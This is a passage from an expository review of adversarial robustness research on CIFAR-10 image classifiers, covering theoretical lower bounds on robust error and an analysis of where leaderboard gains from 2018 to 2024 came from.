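In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculated the lowest possible error rate on a given dataset with two equally common classes, rather than arguing from general geometry. If an attacker can turn a cat and a dog into the same picture, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. With 100 cats and 100 dogs, and 30 such pairs that share no members, at least 30 of the 200 images will be misclassified. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, finds the largest possible set of pairs. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves the resulting bound.

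The lower bound on error can be high when classes overlap. If two bell-shaped clouds of points have standard deviation 1 and centres 4 units apart, the best possible classifier errs on 2.3% of points without an attack and on 15.9% when an attacker can move each point by 1 unit. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, the bound is zero. Yang and colleagues found that no two images from different classes are within 16 levels of each other, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 levels cannot make two of them identical. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between trained networks' error and the bound widens as the allowed perturbation grows, most of all on CIFAR-10.

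Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derived related bounds from the shape of the class distributions. Unlike Gilmer and colleagues' theorem, these bounds apply even if the classifier makes no ordinary errors.

With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of images can be confused is not enough to determine the best possible accuracy. Suppose any two of a cat, a dog and a horse can be confused, but no single picture is within reach of all three. A classifier that answers at random between the two possible animals gets each right half the time. If one picture is within reach of all three, the best it can do is a third. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) recorded every such conflict in a network of links between images. They then used linear programming to find the highest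 average chance of a correct answer, given that the chances within each conflict can add up to no more than 1.

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the lowest possible error was zero at L2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, which are two and four times the leaderboard's. The best networks with certified robustness got 60% and 80% of images wrong at those budgets, respectively. In a smaller test with planes, birds and ships, a WideResNet-28-10 was trained with a variant of adversarial training. Its error did not fall much below 60% at a budget where the lowest possible error was near zero, and random guessing would give 67%. Larger networks reduced error only slightly at small budgets and not at all at large ones.

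Dai and colleagues called this result evidence of "considerable progress to be made". It does show that conflicts between known images are not what limits current methods. But the calculation treats the 50,000 training images as the only images that exist. A classifier could reach the optimum by memorising them and might still do badly on new images. An error bound of zero therefore doesn't show that perfect robustness on new images is possible.

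### The ceiling from Bayes error

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) put the highest possible certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at only 67.49%. They attribute this limit to Bayes error, the error that even a perfect classifier makes because the same picture can belong to more than one class. For example, a small, blurred photograph may not contain enough information to distinguish a cat from the back of a dog.

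Zhang and Sun argued that requiring robustness adds to this uncertainty. A robust classifier must give every point within the perturbation budget of an image the same label as that image, which amounts to spreading each class's distribution over its surroundings. Where the spread distributions overlap, labels conflict. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset whose distribution had a known formula, this spreading raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The ceiling on robust accuracy was 85.72%, and a trained network reached 84.24%. The method seems to work well when the distribution is known.

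For CIFAR-10 the distribution is unknown, and the 67.49% ceiling is hard to believe. It applies to a budget of 2/255, and Zhang and Sun found that the ceiling falls as the budget grows. But the record network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, and its robust accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high, because the larger budget includes every change the smaller one allows. Both numbers could be right only if attacks had missed adversarial examples for more than 6% of the test images. This is possible, since attacks give only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, but it is unlikely because AutoAttack's results agree closely with those of a large pool of other attacks.

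The more likely cause is how they estimated the distribution. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small cloud of probability around each known image and adds the clouds up. In 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 images are very sparse, so the overlap depends heavily on the clouds' width. The nearest training images from different classes are 54 levels apart, so overlap at a budget of 2 levels must come from the clouds and not from any observed pair.

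In reply to this kind of objection, Zhang and Sun argued that well-separated samples can still have uncertain labels, and noted that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed on over a third of the images. But Zhang and Sun put the ordinary Bayes error at about 5% or less, so most of their 32.5% irreducible error comes from the smearing step. The ceiling also depends on requiring the classifier to be right at every point within the budget. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) found that if the classifier only has to be right at most of those points, the ceiling matches that of a much smaller budget.

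### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Recent theorems mostly describe how much a classifier must give up to be robust as the perturbation budget ε grows, rather than trying to prove robustness impossible. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the classifier-independent bounds to loss functions other than a simple count of errors. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems in which the classifier's boundary can take any shape. They proved that the largest distance between the best robust boundary and the best ordinary one grows at most in proportion to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the ordinary boundary is. A tiny budget therefore cannot force a large shift in the boundary, but the constants are unknown, so the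 theorem gives no figure for CIFAR-10.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) separates two sources of error that a leaderboard score combines: learning from limited data, and the perturbations themselves, whose error remains however much data there is. The first is larger when the perturbations are below a certain size, which depends on the amount of data, and the second is larger above it. Knowing which side of this threshold CIFAR-10 is on at 8/255 would help in understanding the plateau, but the formula requires the smoothness of real image classes, which is unknown. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reviews the sphere theorems and concludes that they are probably not enough by themselves to explain adversarial examples in practice.

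### How much of the gap these limits explain

The record network misclassifies 26.29% of the test images under perturbations of up to 8/255. It gets 6.32% wrong without any attack, and the other 20% only under attack. The table compares this with the limits calculated for CIFAR-10.

| Source | Norm and budget | Main assumption | Error that no classifier can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | the classifier already gets about 6% of clean images wrong | 18% at most |
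| Bhagoji and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | the known images are the whole distribution; two classes at a time | 0% |
| Dai and colleagues | L2, 1.0 and 2.0 | the training images are the whole distribution | 0% |
| Zhang and Sun | L-infinity, 2/255 | clouds around known images give the true distribution | 32.5% |

Concentration can explain at most about 18 of the 26 points, which leaves at least 8 unexplained, and 6 of those 18 are ordinary errors assumed in the calculation. The true contribution could be much smaller, because 18% is only the best result of one search. The transport bounds explain none of the gap. The Bayes-error figure is larger than the gap, so it cannot be a reliable guide to it.

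So nobody has proved that there is a ceiling near 74%, or that 100% is possible on new photographs. The plateau is poor evidence of a ceiling, because the record also paused near 66% in 2021 and 2022 before rising again. None of these calculations counts attacked images that people can no longer recognise, and including them would lower the achievable score. The calculations also address only whether a robust classifier exists, not how much data, network size or computation is needed to find one, which may be more than researchers have used.

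## 2018–2021: how much data, model size and computation robustness might require

Between 2018 and 2021, theorists proved that robustness can take far more training images, computation or parameters than ordinary learning. The proofs concern simplified data and give no exact requirement for CIFAR-10, but in each case the researchers drew tentative conclusions about real images.

### Robust accuracy can take more examples

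Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied artificial "pictures" made of d random numbers. In one class, each number averages either +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern, and in the other class every sign is reversed. The numbers vary so much around these averages that any single one reveals almost nothing about the class.

The simplest way to learn is to use one labelled picture as the classifier's weights. The classifier then multiplies each number in a new picture by the matching number in the training picture and adds up the products. With d = 3,072, as on CIFAR-10, and a noise standard deviation of 4.8, the total for two pictures of the same class averages about 3,072 and has a standard deviation of about 1,300. It falls below zero less than 1% of the time, so one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy.

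If an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.25, moving each one against the sign of its weight lowers the total by about 3,000. That leaves the total near zero on average, and the classifier gets about half of the attacked pictures wrong. The attack works because weights copied from one noisy picture are mostly noise, which doesn't help the classifier but lets the attacker lower the total further. Averaging several examples cancels much of the noise. With five examples, the attack lowers the total by only about 1,460, and the error under attack typically falls below 1%.

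Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples n needed for robust accuracy grows with the dimension, even when one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy:

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ C\,\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}$$

Here ε is the largest shift allowed, and c and C are constants. A picture with twice the width and height has four times as many numbers, so training needs about twice as many examples. With the constants from the proof, the lower limit for a picture of 3,072 numbers is less than one example, so the theorem shows how fast the requirement grows but not how large it is.

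The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. With too few examples, the best estimate of the pattern of averages is so weak that every number in it is smaller than ε. An attacker can subtract this estimate from pictures of one class and add it to pictures of the other. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples, so any classifier trained on them is right half the time. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) credits Bhagoji and colleagues with extending the result from L-infinity to other Lp norms.

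How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. If every number in the input is exactly +1 or −1, rounding to the nearer of the two undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy as well. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of training images a robust MNIST network needed, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

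They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more training images than reaching it without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

Schmidt and colleagues found that a network adversarially trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set classified nearly all the training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it was mainly its robustness that failed to carry over to new images. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. They acknowledged that their theorem may not hold in practice if real images are less noisy than in the theorem's model of the data.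 An algorithm with built-in knowledge of images may also need fewer examples, because the theorem covers algorithms that must work for almost any class averages.

### A robust classifier that no efficient algorithm finds

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) doubted that data was the bottleneck. They gave four possible reasons why known classifiers are not robust: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

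They challenged the data explanation by proving that an algorithm with unlimited time can often find a robust classifier from relatively few examples. The algorithm tests every candidate classifier on the training data and keeps the best, and the number of training examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The example above has 2³⁰⁷² possible patterns of averages, or about 10⁹²⁵. The number of training examples needed is proportional to only 3,072, but no computer could test all the patterns. This does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because "few" here includes a requirement that grows with the square root of d.

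Averaging makes the exhaustive search unnecessary in that example. Bubeck and colleagues built a task for which they could prove that a broad class of algorithms has no such shortcut. Its pictures look like random noise in every direction except a few hidden ones, where the two classes occupy different positions. In a simplified version with one hidden direction, the first class is at −1 or +1 with equal probability. The second is at 0 two-thirds of the time, and at −1.73 or +1.73 one-sixth of the time each. Both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and no skew, exactly like a standard bell curve. Anyone who knows the hidden direction can tell them apart even after a small change to the picture, because their positions are always at least 0.73 apart. The full construction uses more positions, so that many more such averages match. It also uses several hidden directions, which move the classes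 further apart.

The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data. They include gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Unless a query tests nearly the right directions, the average it returns looks like that of pure noise. There are exponentially many possible sets of hidden directions and each query can rule out only a tiny share of them, so the algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the averages are extremely precise.

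The task described so far is hard even without an attacker. Bubeck and colleagues made ordinary learning trivial by adding a number to each picture, 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. A classifier can read the label from that number, but an attacker who may change it by more than ρ can erase this difference, leaving the classifier with the original hard task.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the result to every efficient algorithm, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is hard. In their task, a classifier must distinguish truly random bits from the output of a generator based on the product of two large primes. Knowing the primes makes this easy, but the training data do not reveal them in a form an efficient algorithm can use. The conference version, *Adversarial Examples from Computational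 Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019), reports a flaw in this construction. If an attacker corrupts the generator's starting value, even someone who knows the primes may be unable to classify the bits efficiently. Akshay Degwekar and Vinod Vaikuntanathan found the flaw and showed that an error-correcting code fixes it.

Robust learning is provably far harder than ordinary learning on these tasks, but that doesn't establish that the same is true for photographs. Bubeck and colleagues called a similar proof for natural data the most important open question for their thesis, and noted that there was no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

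CIFAR-10 is clearly easier than their tasks, in which efficient algorithms do barely better than chance under attack. Adversarial training, which uses gradient descent, has produced networks that classify 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% by chance. A milder form of the same computational hardness could still cause some of the remaining errors. The gap in accuracy between training and test images doesn't show whether it does, because a large network could also memorise the training examples of a computationally hard task and fail on new ones.

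### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how large a network has to be. They measured its robustness by its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of L2 distance between inputs. Suppose a network outputs +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. An attacker then has to move the cat picture by at least 0.5 to bring the output down to zero. Up to constants and logarithms, the law is

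$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of training images and d the number of values in each image. σ² is the label noise, the part of the labels' variance that nobody could predict from the images. γ is how far the network's average squared error on the training set falls below σ². For fixed γ and σ, a network with only n parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of order √d, while keeping the constant near 1 takes about n × d parameters.

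Bubeck and Sellke's proof assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which a smooth function gives nearly the same output on nearly all inputs. If the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1, such a function is very unlikely to match them. For n images of dimension d, the probability is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where L is the function's Lipschitz constant. A network with p parameters of reasonable size can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels.

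The law is nearly the best possible. A function can store every training image with its label and place a smooth bump around each one, which takes n(d + 1) parameters, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10. This function is smooth and fits the training set, but it is useless on new photographs because it outputs zero far from the stored images.

| Training set | Images (n) | Values per image (d) | n × d | Bubeck and Sellke's adjusted estimate |
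|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million | 1 to 10 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | – |
| Synthetic images of CIFAR-10 size | 50 million | 3,072 | 154 billion | – |
| ImageNet | 14 million | about 200,000 | 2.8 trillion | 10 to 100 billion |

The last column replaces d with a smaller "effective dimension", because real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows. Bubeck and Sellke called this comparison "highly speculative". Networks trained by Mądry and colleagues reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST with some 200,000 parameters, about 1/235 of n × d and a fifth of the low end of the adjusted estimate. Accuracy rose to about 95% at 3 million parameters, which is within the estimated range. The estimates depend heavily on the dimension chosen. One published estimate of ImageNet's dimension is about 40. If that also held for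 CIFAR-10, 154 million would shrink to 2 million, and 154 billion to 2 billion.

### Why n × d is not an exact requirement

The assumption about label noise is an even bigger obstacle to taking these numbers literally. If the class depended only on whether a picture was bright or dark, and every label was correct, a function with a couple of parameters could fit any number of pictures smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke exclude such cases by assuming that the labels are partly random. Their law applies only to a network that fits the training labels more closely than it could without memorising some of this randomness.

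For example, if 2% of the labels are random mistakes, a network that learns the real classes and gets those 2% "wrong" is exempt from the size requirement. Bubeck and Sellke pointed out that stopping training early could avoid the need for a large network in this way, and cited experiments that supported the idea. Nobody knows the true label noise of CIFAR-10, but Bubeck and Sellke tentatively interpreted the ordinary test error of good models as label noise.

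The law also concerns L2 smoothness and error on the training set, while the main leaderboard measures accuracy on new images under L-infinity attacks. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between these quantities a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derived a link for arbitrary data, but its general bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only as n^(1/d), the same rate that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* established. For images with d = 3,072 dimensions, increasing the number of training examples n from 50,000 to 50 million raises n^(1/d) by about 0.2%. The much stronger original law therefore depends on the assumption that images, or clusters of them, satisfy isoperimetry.

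Later theorems generalize the law but still require label noise. Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves it, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer piecewise-linear networks with no limit on the size of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that the law needs such a limit for three-layer networks. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a version for classifiers, again with about n × d parameters, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) uses the original law as the baseline for further extensions.

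### How the predictions compared with practice

Many people took the law as a reason to build larger networks. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022) presented it as an explanation for the success of scaling in general. Bubeck and Sellke raised the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because networks were about a hundred times too small.

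On CIFAR-10, extra parameters alone helped little. WideResNet-70-16, which set the 2020 record, has about 267 million parameters, well above the n × d figure of 154 million for the original training set, yet attacks could still make it misclassify a third of the test images. This doesn't contradict the law, which gives a size that is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

Extra training data, by contrast, made networks of similar size much more robust, as Schmidt and colleagues' experiments had led people to expect. The law, read literally, suggests the opposite, because a thousand times more images would raise the minimum Lipschitz constant of a fixed network about 32-fold if the network still fitted the noise in the labels. The extra data probably helped in part because the networks could no longer memorise so many individual labels.

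The benefit of synthetic data is harder to reconcile with Schmidt and colleagues' theorem. A generative model fitted only to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images adds no new information about the world, and the theorem's lower limit applies to any algorithm, including one that first generates more images. If synthetic images improve robustness, earlier training methods must have missed some of the useful information in the original photographs. At least part of the apparent shortage of data was therefore due to how those methods used the data.

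## 2018–2023: where the leaderboard gains came from

The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 71.07% in 2023. The record-setting networks differ in training method, size and number of training images, so the record alone doesn't show which change mattered most. Comparing leaderboard entries that differ in as few ways as possible gives a rough answer.

Many researchers have trained WideResNet-34-10, the network that held the 2018 record, so its results can be compared across years. With only the 50,000 original training images, its best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 44.04% in 2018, 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022, which no later entry with the same network and images has beaten. Better training methods therefore added 14 points, 12 of them by the end of 2020. Larger networks have done little better without additional or generated images, and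 the best such entry of any size, from 2024, has 58.09%.

### The TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced the method behind the 2019 figure, called TRADES. They divided a network's errors under attack into two parts: images it gets wrong even without an attack, and images it gets right until an attacker changes them. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

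$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x_i'}\,L\big(f(x_i),\,f(x_i')\big)\right]$$

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for image x, and x′ is any image within the perturbation budget of x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term, weighted by 1/λ, measures how much an attacker can change the probabilities, whether or not the network's original answer was right.

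Suppose a network gives a clean picture of a cat 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", and an attacker can bring this to 50% each. The first term, the loss on the clean picture, is 0.11. The second term is the difference between the clean and attacked predictions, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are equal. Here it is 0.37. Zhang and colleagues gave the second term a weight of 6 in their best CIFAR-10 network, which raises it to 2.2, so training would mostly make the prediction more stable. Standard adversarial training uses only the loss on the attacked picture, which is 0.69.

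The weight on the second term of the TRADES loss lets researchers trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. On a smaller network, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy against PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The second term measures the difference between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. At the clean image, both this difference and its gradient are zero, so TRADES first adds a little random noise to give PGD a nonzero gradient.

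Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% accuracy against twenty steps of PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network that Mądry and colleagues had released. The improvement looked large and seemed to come from a better loss function.

### Early stopping and weight decay

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that most of these gains could be explained simply by stopping training earlier. They repeated the training procedure of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout. Its accuracy against PGD peaked at 56.8% about halfway through, shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights). By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

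Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks became less robust on new images as training continued, which they called robust overfitting. This happened on all four datasets they tried, whereas ordinary networks can usually memorise their training images without getting worse on new ones. On ImageNet, training one publicly released network for longer cut its accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 37.3% to 14.5%. Larger networks also overfitted, but their peak robustness was still higher than that of smaller networks.

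TRADES had avoided overfitting because its developers, Zhang and colleagues, stopped training one pass through the data after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy against PGD fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. When they instead stopped plain adversarial training at its best point, it reached 57.7% against the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, about a point more than TRADES. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains from new algorithms. They chose the stopping point using test results, which can overstate a method's accuracy, but on another network, choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

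Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that other routine settings mattered just as much. One was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update and so discourages memorisation. Of 21 methods whose settings they tabulated, four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine 0.0002 and eight 0.0005. Raising weight decay alone from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy barely changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. Many papers had claimed smaller gains than this for a new method while comparing it with methods that used different settings.

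The 52.19% figure comes from plain adversarial training on the original images. It is 8 points above the 2018 record on the same type of network and only 1 point below the TRADES entry. Most of the apparent progress of 2019 could therefore have been achieved with the 2017 method and better settings.

TRADES seems to help a little. Pang and colleagues retrained it with the higher weight decay and got about 53.8%, between one and two points more than plain adversarial training. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) stopped both methods early and found an advantage of about one point, contradicting Rice and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues used stronger attacks, so their estimate is probably better.

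The next gain, to 56.17% in 2020, came from adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during each training step. It favours weights for which the loss stays low when they shift slightly, and networks with such weights tend to do better on new images.

### Testing one change at a time

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to measure the effect of individual choices. Their baseline, a WideResNet-28-10 with plain adversarial training and early stopping, had a robust accuracy of 50.80% when trained on the original images alone and 58.41% when trained with 500,000 additional photographs. Repeated runs typically differed by about a quarter of a percentage point.

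| Single change to the baseline | Gain with original images only | Gain with 500,000 added photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Larger network (WideResNet-46-20) | +2.4 | +2.7 |
| Weight averaging | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| SiLU activation function | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Training for twice as long | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the average for testing. At each step, the average moves about 0.5% of the way towards the current weights. The averaged network is less sensitive to exactly when training stops. Each unit in a network applies a simple rule, called an activation function, to its input, and SiLU is a smooth alternative to the usual one.

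Not every refinement improved robustness when tested with strong attacks. MART, a form of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently, gave no gain with the added photographs. One large MART network kept 71.08% accuracy against twenty steps of PGD but only 60.63% against the stronger attacks, so even a form of adversarial training can mask gradients to some degree.

When Gowal and colleagues enlarged their network equally with and without added photographs, as in the table, the gains were nearly the same. Their leaderboard entries misleadingly suggest that size helps only when there is enough data, because they compare different increases in size. Without added photographs, going from 186 million to 267 million parameters gains 0.3 points (56.82% to 57.14%). With them, going from 36 million to 267 million gains 3.1 points (62.76% to 65.87%). Later entries also suggest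 that moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, adds roughly 3 points.

### Half a million extra photographs

Adding photographs raised the baseline by 7.6 points, far more than any change in the table. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues had selected them for *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 also came. Most pictures in that collection show something outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a network to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh, "none of these", and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each of the ten. They left out any that closely resembled a test image.

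Carmon and colleagues labelled extra pictures with an ordinary classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks. Some of its labels were wrong. It didn't need to be robust, because it saw only clean pictures. They then trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on the original and extra pictures together. Its accuracy against their strongest PGD attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. They attributed the 7-point gain to the extra pictures. In a later test with AutoAttack, its accuracy was 59.53%, the 2019 record.

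Carmon and colleagues also tested whether the extra pictures or their labels mattered. SVHN, a collection of house-number images, includes 531,000 extra human-labelled images. Adding these images with machine-made labels raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using the human labels instead raised it to only 86.4%. This makes sense because much of robustness consists of giving the same answer for an image and its close neighbours, which a network can learn without labels. The second term of TRADES, for example, contains no label. Carmon and colleagues also proved that, for the artificial data of Schmidt and colleagues, the extra examples that robustness requires need no human labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), published in the same month, also used unlabelled pictures from the Tiny Images collection.

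The supply of useful photographs soon ran low. Carmon and colleagues got about half of their total gain from a fifth of the pictures, although they warned that their settings made the trend hard to judge. Gowal and colleagues selected new sets from the same collection and measured robust accuracies of 57.29% with 200,000 pictures, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. They took the best-matching pictures first, so the larger sets contained more pictures that did not really belong to any CIFAR-10 class.

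### Images generated from the training set

Researchers also used generative models to get more images. They fitted a model to the 50,000 training images, used it to produce millions more, and trained a classifier on both. RobustBench does not count the generated images as extra data. The table compares leaderboard entries that all use WideResNet-70-16. The CIFAR-100 figures come from the RobustBench list for that dataset.

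| Images added to the training set | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 57.14% | 30.03% |
| Real photographs (2020) | 65.87% | 36.88% |
| 1 million generated images (2021) | 64.20% | 34.64% |
| 100 million generated images (2021) | 66.10% | – |
| 50 million images from a better generator (2023) | 70.69% | 42.66% |

Generated images can help without adding new information, much as mirror images of the training photographs do. The network learns from a mirror image that a cat facing left is still a cat, which it had not learned from the original photograph. A generator can learn many subtler variations from the data, such as plausible combinations of pose, colour and background, and its images fill in some of the space between the original ones. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which contains the 64.20%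 result, attributes the gain to this variety.

Generated images also make it harder for a network to memorise its training data. In a typical run of 200 passes through the data, a network trains on each of the 50,000 original images 200 times, or 10 million images in all. With 50 million generated images, it could train for that long without repeating any. Robust overfitting is one of the main limits on adversarial training with the original set, so the reduced memorisation probably accounts for much of the benefit.

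Other ways of varying the images can produce some of the same gain. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports a gain of 2.87 points over Gowal and colleagues' 57.20%, without additional data, from techniques such as Cutout, which blanks out part of a picture, and MixUp, which blends two pictures. Earlier researchers, including Rice and colleagues, had found little benefit from these techniques, but they became useful when combined with weight averaging. Some of the table's 7-point gain for the first million generated images may therefore come from better augmentation.

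Increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 100 million added only 1.9 points, and the 100 million did about as well as half a million real photographs. Image quality mattered more. Wang and colleagues (2023) used a better diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, and gained 4.6 points with half as many images. On the smaller WideResNet-28-10, 20 million images from the better model gave 67.31%, while 100 million of the older images gave 63.38%.

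Part of that improvement came from better recognition of unperturbed images. Between the 66.10% and 70.69% networks, clean accuracy rose from 88.74% to 93.25%. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, the share that stayed correct under attack rose only from 74.5% to 75.8%. With the first million generated images, that share had risen from 67.0% to 72.5%. The better generator seems to have helped mainly by making the network more accurate overall.

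### Adding up the shares

The next table shows one path from the 2018 record to the 2023 record. All figures are from the leaderboard except 52.19%, which is Pang and colleagues' result.

| Change | Robust accuracy before and after | Gain in points | Share of the rise | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better settings for plain adversarial training | 44.04% to 52.19% | 8.15 | 30% | early stopping, weight decay and training length changed together |
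| New loss and weight perturbation | 52.19% to 56.17% | 3.98 | 15% | other differences in settings |
| Larger network (WideResNet-34-10 to 70-16) | 56.17% to 57.14% | 0.97 | 4% | weight averaging and SiLU replaced weight perturbation |
| First million generated images | 57.14% to 64.20% | 7.06 | 26% | better augmentation |
| 100 million generated images instead of 1 million | 64.20% to 66.10% | 1.90 | 7% | training length |
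| Better generator | 66.10% to 70.69% | 4.59 | 17% | longer training |
| Modified architecture (RaWideResNet-70-16) | 70.69% to 71.07% | 0.38 | 1% | small differences in settings |

On this path, half of the rise came from generated images and 30% from better settings. The remaining 20% came from new training methods and changes to the network.

These shares are approximate and depend on the order of the steps. The figure for network size is almost certainly too low, since direct comparisons suggest 2 to 3 points. If augmentation accounts for 2.87 of the 7.06 points credited to the first million images, the share for generated images falls from 50% to about 40%. Gowal and colleagues found that longer training made networks worse, but a network with many more images can train for longer before it overfits. This makes the effect of training length hard to separate from that of the number of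 images, especially since the leaderboard does not list how long each network trained.

The timing of the gains is clearer than their exact size. Most of the improvement in training methods came before the end of 2020, and much of it came from one-time corrections, such as stopping training early and using the right weight decay. Adding real photographs had already stopped improving results at about half a million. The record then hardly moved until better image generators became available in 2023. This explanation fits the pause in 2021 and 2022 fairly well, but it does not explain why nobody found a better training method in those years.

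### How many entries set a record

The 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard come from 68 separate projects, nearly all of them research papers. Nine of these projects set a record when they appeared, including the 2018 project that started the series. Three others came out in the same month as a better result and may have held the record briefly. The exact number is uncertain because the leaderboard gives only a conference and year for many entries.

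| Record | Robust accuracy | Gain in points | Added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 44.04% | – | none |
| TRADES, 2019 | 53.08% | 9.04 | none |
| Pre-training on ImageNet, 2019 | 54.92% | 1.84 | real |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 59.53% | 4.61 | real |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 65.87% | 6.34 | real |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation*, 2021 | 66.56% | 0.69 | real |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 70.69% | 4.13 | generated |
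| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 71.07% | 0.38 | generated |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 73.71% | 2.64 | generated |

Every record after TRADES used additional images of some kind.

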